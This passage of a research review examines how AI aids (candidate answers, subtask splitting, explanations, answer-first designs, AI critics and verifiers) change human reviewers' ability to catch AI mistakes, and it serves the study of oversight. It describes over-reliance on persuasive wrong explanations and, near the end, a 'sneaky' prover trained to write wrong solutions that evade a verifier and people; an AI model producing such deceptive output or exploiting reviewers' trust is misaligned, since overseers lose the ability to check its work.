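The first aid showed raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order and without the model's confidence, so that raters would not simply pick the one with the highest confidence. The second aid, called iterative subtask delegation, used Google's Gemini to split a question into smaller ones. Gemini tried each smaller question several times and filled in an answer where its attempts were consistent. The rater could edit these answers and answered the remaining questions. Gemini then either split the unresolved questions further or combined the answers into a final one for the rater to review.

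The table separates the questions each AI got wrong from those it got right. The figures for right answers follow from the shares Shi and colleagues report.

| Aid | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (questions split by Sonnet's answers) | 36.7% | 76% | 62.5% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 20.6% | 84% | 61.7% |
| None (questions split by Gemini's answers) | 36.2% | 78% | 62.5% |
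| Subtasks from Gemini | 21.8% | 89% | 64.5% |

Overall scores hardly changed, but people corrected about 40% fewer of the AI's errors. With candidate answers, even always choosing the better of the person's answer and Sonnet's would score only about 72%, down from 78%. On unsafe detailed plans, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.

Showing alternatives helped ImageNet's workers tell similar labels apart, but it did not help raters much here. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time in one set of questions about deception and 16% in a set about people's preferences. Seeing the names of two similar terriers helps a person know what to look for, but seeing a list of plausible answers about a chatbot's honesty may not.

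The subtasks often left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks. Subtasks can also fail to address the purpose of the original task. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Xu and colleagues (2026) in which subtasks helped with factual questions but not with detecting deception, because the subtasks covered what a conversation was about and not whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

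These comparisons are observational because Shi and colleagues collected the three versions in separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random. The groups may have differed in skill or effort. Only 11 people answered the questions about unsafe plans without an aid. Each aid also used a different AI, so the results can't show which aid is better. The Sonnet and Gemini answers used to split the questions came from separate runs, and for two sets of factual questions those runs had web search, which the aids lacked. Raters may therefore have seen worse advice than the comparison suggests.

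Small differences in data collection can also look like an effect of the aids. In an early version of the data, one set of questions had about seven unaided answers per question but only three aided ones. A vote among seven people is usually more accurate than a vote among three, so the aids looked worse than they were until the researchers removed the extra answers. The loss of corrections is still credible, because randomised experiments with explanations found something similar.

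### Explanations beside an answer

Explanations can help developers look for shortcuts, but a reviewer usually wants to know whether a particular answer is right. Many early studies reported that explanations made people more accurate at judging this. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with an AI that was right 87% of the time. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often, including an explanation they don't read, raises their accuracy.

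Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as people. In their experiments, 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the words that had influenced the AI scored 88%. No kind of explanation, even one written by a person, significantly improved on showing just the AI's answer and confidence in any task.

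The average combined two opposite effects. For beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on book reviews for themselves and learned to rely on it less. Participants could learn this because they found out after every answer whether they had been right.

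*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that, in general, an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. If an AI claims that a maze has an exit and draws the route, a person can check whether the route crosses any walls. If an AI highlights the words that made it call a review positive, the person learns what influenced the AI but still has to judge the review. Even the route can only confirm the claim, not disprove it, because if it runs into a wall, the maze may still have another way out.

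They tabulate 29 results from earlier experiments by whether people working with an AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The team outperformed both in all five results where they judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It failed to do so in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three it outperformed both even without explanations.

This pattern is less conclusive than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. They count written reasons as verifiable in some rows of their table but not in others. One of their five successes, a trivia experiment, is listed as a failure in an earlier paper by Bansal and colleagues, which Fok and Weld co-wrote, because the AI outperformed top players. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues are stronger support, since the same route helped when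 drawn on the maze but not when written out. Outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone is a harder test than catching more errors, so an explanation can fail it and still be useful.

The difference between reasons and evidence is clearest in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). Eighty online workers judged whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be misleading, and half were true. Some workers saw ten passages from Wikipedia. Others saw a paragraph that an early version of ChatGPT had generated from the same passages, giving a verdict on the claim and the reasons for it. ChatGPT's verdict was correct for 78% of the claims.

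| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy overall | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 49% | 61% | 59% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 54% | 79% | 73% | 2.5 min |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 35% | 87% | 74% | 1.0 min |

On average, explanations were the better aid, because people who read them were equally accurate and much faster. But when ChatGPT was wrong, these readers did worse than people who had nothing to read. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they do not seem to have noticed which ones needed more attention.

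A more accurate AI would make the averages favour explanations further. Suppose it makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 claims and people's error rates stay the same. With explanations, people accept about 33 of the mistakes and reject 124 right answers. With passages, they repeat 23 of the mistakes and misjudge 200 claims the AI got right. Explanations lead to fewer errors in total, but passages are the better choice if missing an AI mistake does more than about eight times as much harm as misjudging a claim the AI got right, ignoring the extra time passages take to read. Each group had only 16 people, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

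Si and colleagues also tried showing ChatGPT's best case for and against each claim. This reduced over-reliance, but accuracy was no better than with passages. An AI that has to argue both sides will sometimes argue badly. For example, ChatGPT's case against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons was that Neptune has 14. Showing the explanation with the passages was no better than showing the passages alone.

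Knowing the subject may protect people from a persuasive explanation, but the evidence conflicts. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of medical diagnosis in which AI explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians accepted an AI's wrong classification of patients and did not use the available information to override it. In one of the two experiments, they also failed to realise that the treatment they were giving had no effect. The treatment was fictitious, so they could learn whether it worked only from the results. Medical knowledge may help doctors reject a wrong diagnosis without helping them learn from new evidence that the AI is wrong.

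### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

If a proposed answer biases people, one remedy is to hide it until they have formed their own. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. In the first design, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In the second, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

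| When people saw the AI's suggestion | Right ingredient, AI wrong | Right ingredient, all meals |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 49% | 42% |
| At once, with an explanation | 8% | 56% |
| After one of the three forcing designs | 27% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled people's accuracy where the AI was wrong, without lowering their overall score. Judging from the figures, accuracy fell by about five points where the AI was right, so people weren't simply rejecting every suggestion. But they still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than people who had never seen its suggestions. The table combines the three designs, so it doesn't show how much answering first helped by itself.

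A trial published in November 2026 tested answering first on its own and found no benefit. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, then gradually lowered its accuracy, from 90% on the first ten sounds to 60% on the second ten, 50% on the third and zero on the last. For the last ten, they also showed a picture of the sound from a different recording, as an additional sign that something was wrong.

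Half of the physicians, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer, could listen again, and gave a final answer. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Among those who answered first, the initial answers did not get significantly worse, so the AI's advice caused the decline in their final answers, and they often changed answers that had been right.

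In the last block, where every suggestion was wrong, physicians who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. There were only two possible answers, so these figures are also the share of AI errors that physicians caught. The researchers had predicted the opposite result. However, physicians varied so much that a simple comparison of the two groups in that block is not significant at the conventional level (p ≈ 0.09). The trial therefore doesn't support answering first as a way to catch errors, but it provides only weak evidence that answering first does harm.

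Differences in the tasks and the comparison groups could explain why the two experiments disagree. When the AI in the meal study made a mistake, it had missed an ingredient visible in the photograph, so anyone who looked carefully could see the mistake. A physician who is unsure about a heart murmur can replay the recording and still be unsure. In the meal study, Buçinca and colleagues compared forcing with suggestions that appeared at once, which let people skip the photograph. In the heart-sound trial, everyone had to listen to the recording before giving a final answer, so even the group that saw the AI's answer first did some of the work that forcing is meant to ensure.

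Answering first can help only if people keep their answer for good reasons. The physicians' confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% made them doubt themselves. By contrast, people in Berger and colleagues' pooled data usually kept their first answer even when the AI was right.

Recording physicians' first answers, before they see the AI's, can also help a hospital detect that the AI has become less reliable, even if the physicians later change them. Only six of the 48 physicians reported this decline on their own. If physicians were right 75% of the time before seeing the AI's answer, and their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, their first answers would match the AI's on 70% of the sounds in the first block and 25% in the last. A hospital that logged first answers from many physicians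 would see this drop, although each physician might notice only a few odd disagreements. Schlicker and colleagues think that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect a malfunction. But collecting first answers takes at least as much work as labelling without AI, so a hospital might ask for them only on a sample of cases.

### AI critics

A critic, the kind of assistant Leike proposed, is an AI model that points out possible flaws in another model's work. OpenAI tested critics on summaries and on code. In *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained a model to write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some in summaries that other people had written to mislead. But counting the flaws readers found doesn't show how often they objected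 to a good summary.

McAleese and colleagues took account of false alarms in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained a model called CriticGPT on code into which people had inserted bugs. It found many bugs but also reported some that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer that did not exist. Shi and colleagues summarise the result less favourably, saying that CriticGPT improved individual people's performance but did not make the combination better than the model alone.

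A critic can also point out failures in much longer work. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built an AI judge for agents that browse the web and fill in forms. It lists a task's requirements, finds the screenshots most relevant to each one, and decides whether the agent succeeded. At least two people independently judged each of 106 recorded tasks, then saw the AI's verdict and reasons and could change their minds.

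Annotators changed 34 verdicts, about one in six, including 31 that went from "success" to "failure" after the judge flagged a problem. One task was to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the right filters, so the annotator trusted the result, but the judge identified a cheaper car in the list. In another task, the agent found the maps of Brooklyn neighbourhoods that the user wanted but never gave the user the list. A person can confirm such failures by looking at the screenshots once they have been pointed out.

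Agreement between the annotators and the judge rose from 0.39 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each of these 31 changes brought an annotator into line with the judge, so agreement would have risen whether the judge was right or wrong. Measuring whether accuracy also rose requires an answer key that doesn't depend on the judge.

A separate set of 140 recordings labelled by in-house experts gives a rough idea of the judge's reliability. The judge caught 99% of the failures but also rejected 32% of the successes. These rates imply that about three in ten of its "failure" verdicts were false alarms. If the same proportion applied to the 31 changed verdicts, about 22 would be corrections and nine would be new mistakes, for a net gain of 13. The gain could be larger, because the annotators had read the judge's reasons and could dismiss the weak ones, or smaller, because the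 researchers had developed the judge on the experts' set. Some people might also have found the failures by taking a second look without the judge, but no group was tested that way.

Agreement between the annotators also can't show whether the judge's reasons helped them catch more errors, because it would rise if both adopted the same mistake from the judge. After seeing the reasons, they disagreed on somewhat fewer tasks, but their agreement score fell slightly, from 0.57 to 0.53. The score corrects for chance, and two people who both usually say "failure" will often agree by chance.

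A critic helps less when it tends to make the same mistakes as the model it is checking. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. Always choosing the better of the two models' answers would have scored 74.9% on the test questions, while always choosing the better of a person's answer and either model's would have scored 78% to 79%. The absence of an objection from the critic is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, and a reviewer who checks only what the critic flags will miss the errors that both models share.

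### Making the answer itself easier to check

An AI system can also supply evidence that a person can check without trusting the system's verdict. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues (2026), in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its conclusion. Similarly, in an experiment by Si and colleagues, passages misled participants less easily than ChatGPT's explanations did. In both cases, the person still has to draw the conclusion. But a source helps only if it contains the answer. The ten passages in Si and colleagues' experiment included all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims, so a careful reader could not have confirmed the rest from the passages alone.

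A test can serve the same purpose for software. In the refund task from *Looks Fine to Me*, an AI system could have proposed testing a charge followed by a refund and let the person state the expected balance. If the system also supplied that balance, it might repeat its misunderstanding, and the faulty program would pass the test.

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with grade-school mathematics. They first found that training a model only to get the right result can make its written solutions harder to check. They then trained two models against each other. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The researchers rewarded a larger model, the prover, for solutions that the verifier judged correct.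 Those solutions had to be correct when the prover was in its helpful role and wrong when it was in its "sneaky" role. The researchers repeated this over several rounds, so the verifier learned from the latest deceptive solutions.

They also asked people to check the solutions under time pressure. As training progressed, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's, whose errors became harder to catch. The helpful prover also gained less accuracy than it could have from training on right answers alone.

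Unlike the models in the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues, Kirchner's helpful prover had to be correct as well as convincing. The researchers could enforce this because every problem had a known answer. Without known answers, developers would need another way to reward correctness, or clearer writing could again make wrong answers more persuasive.
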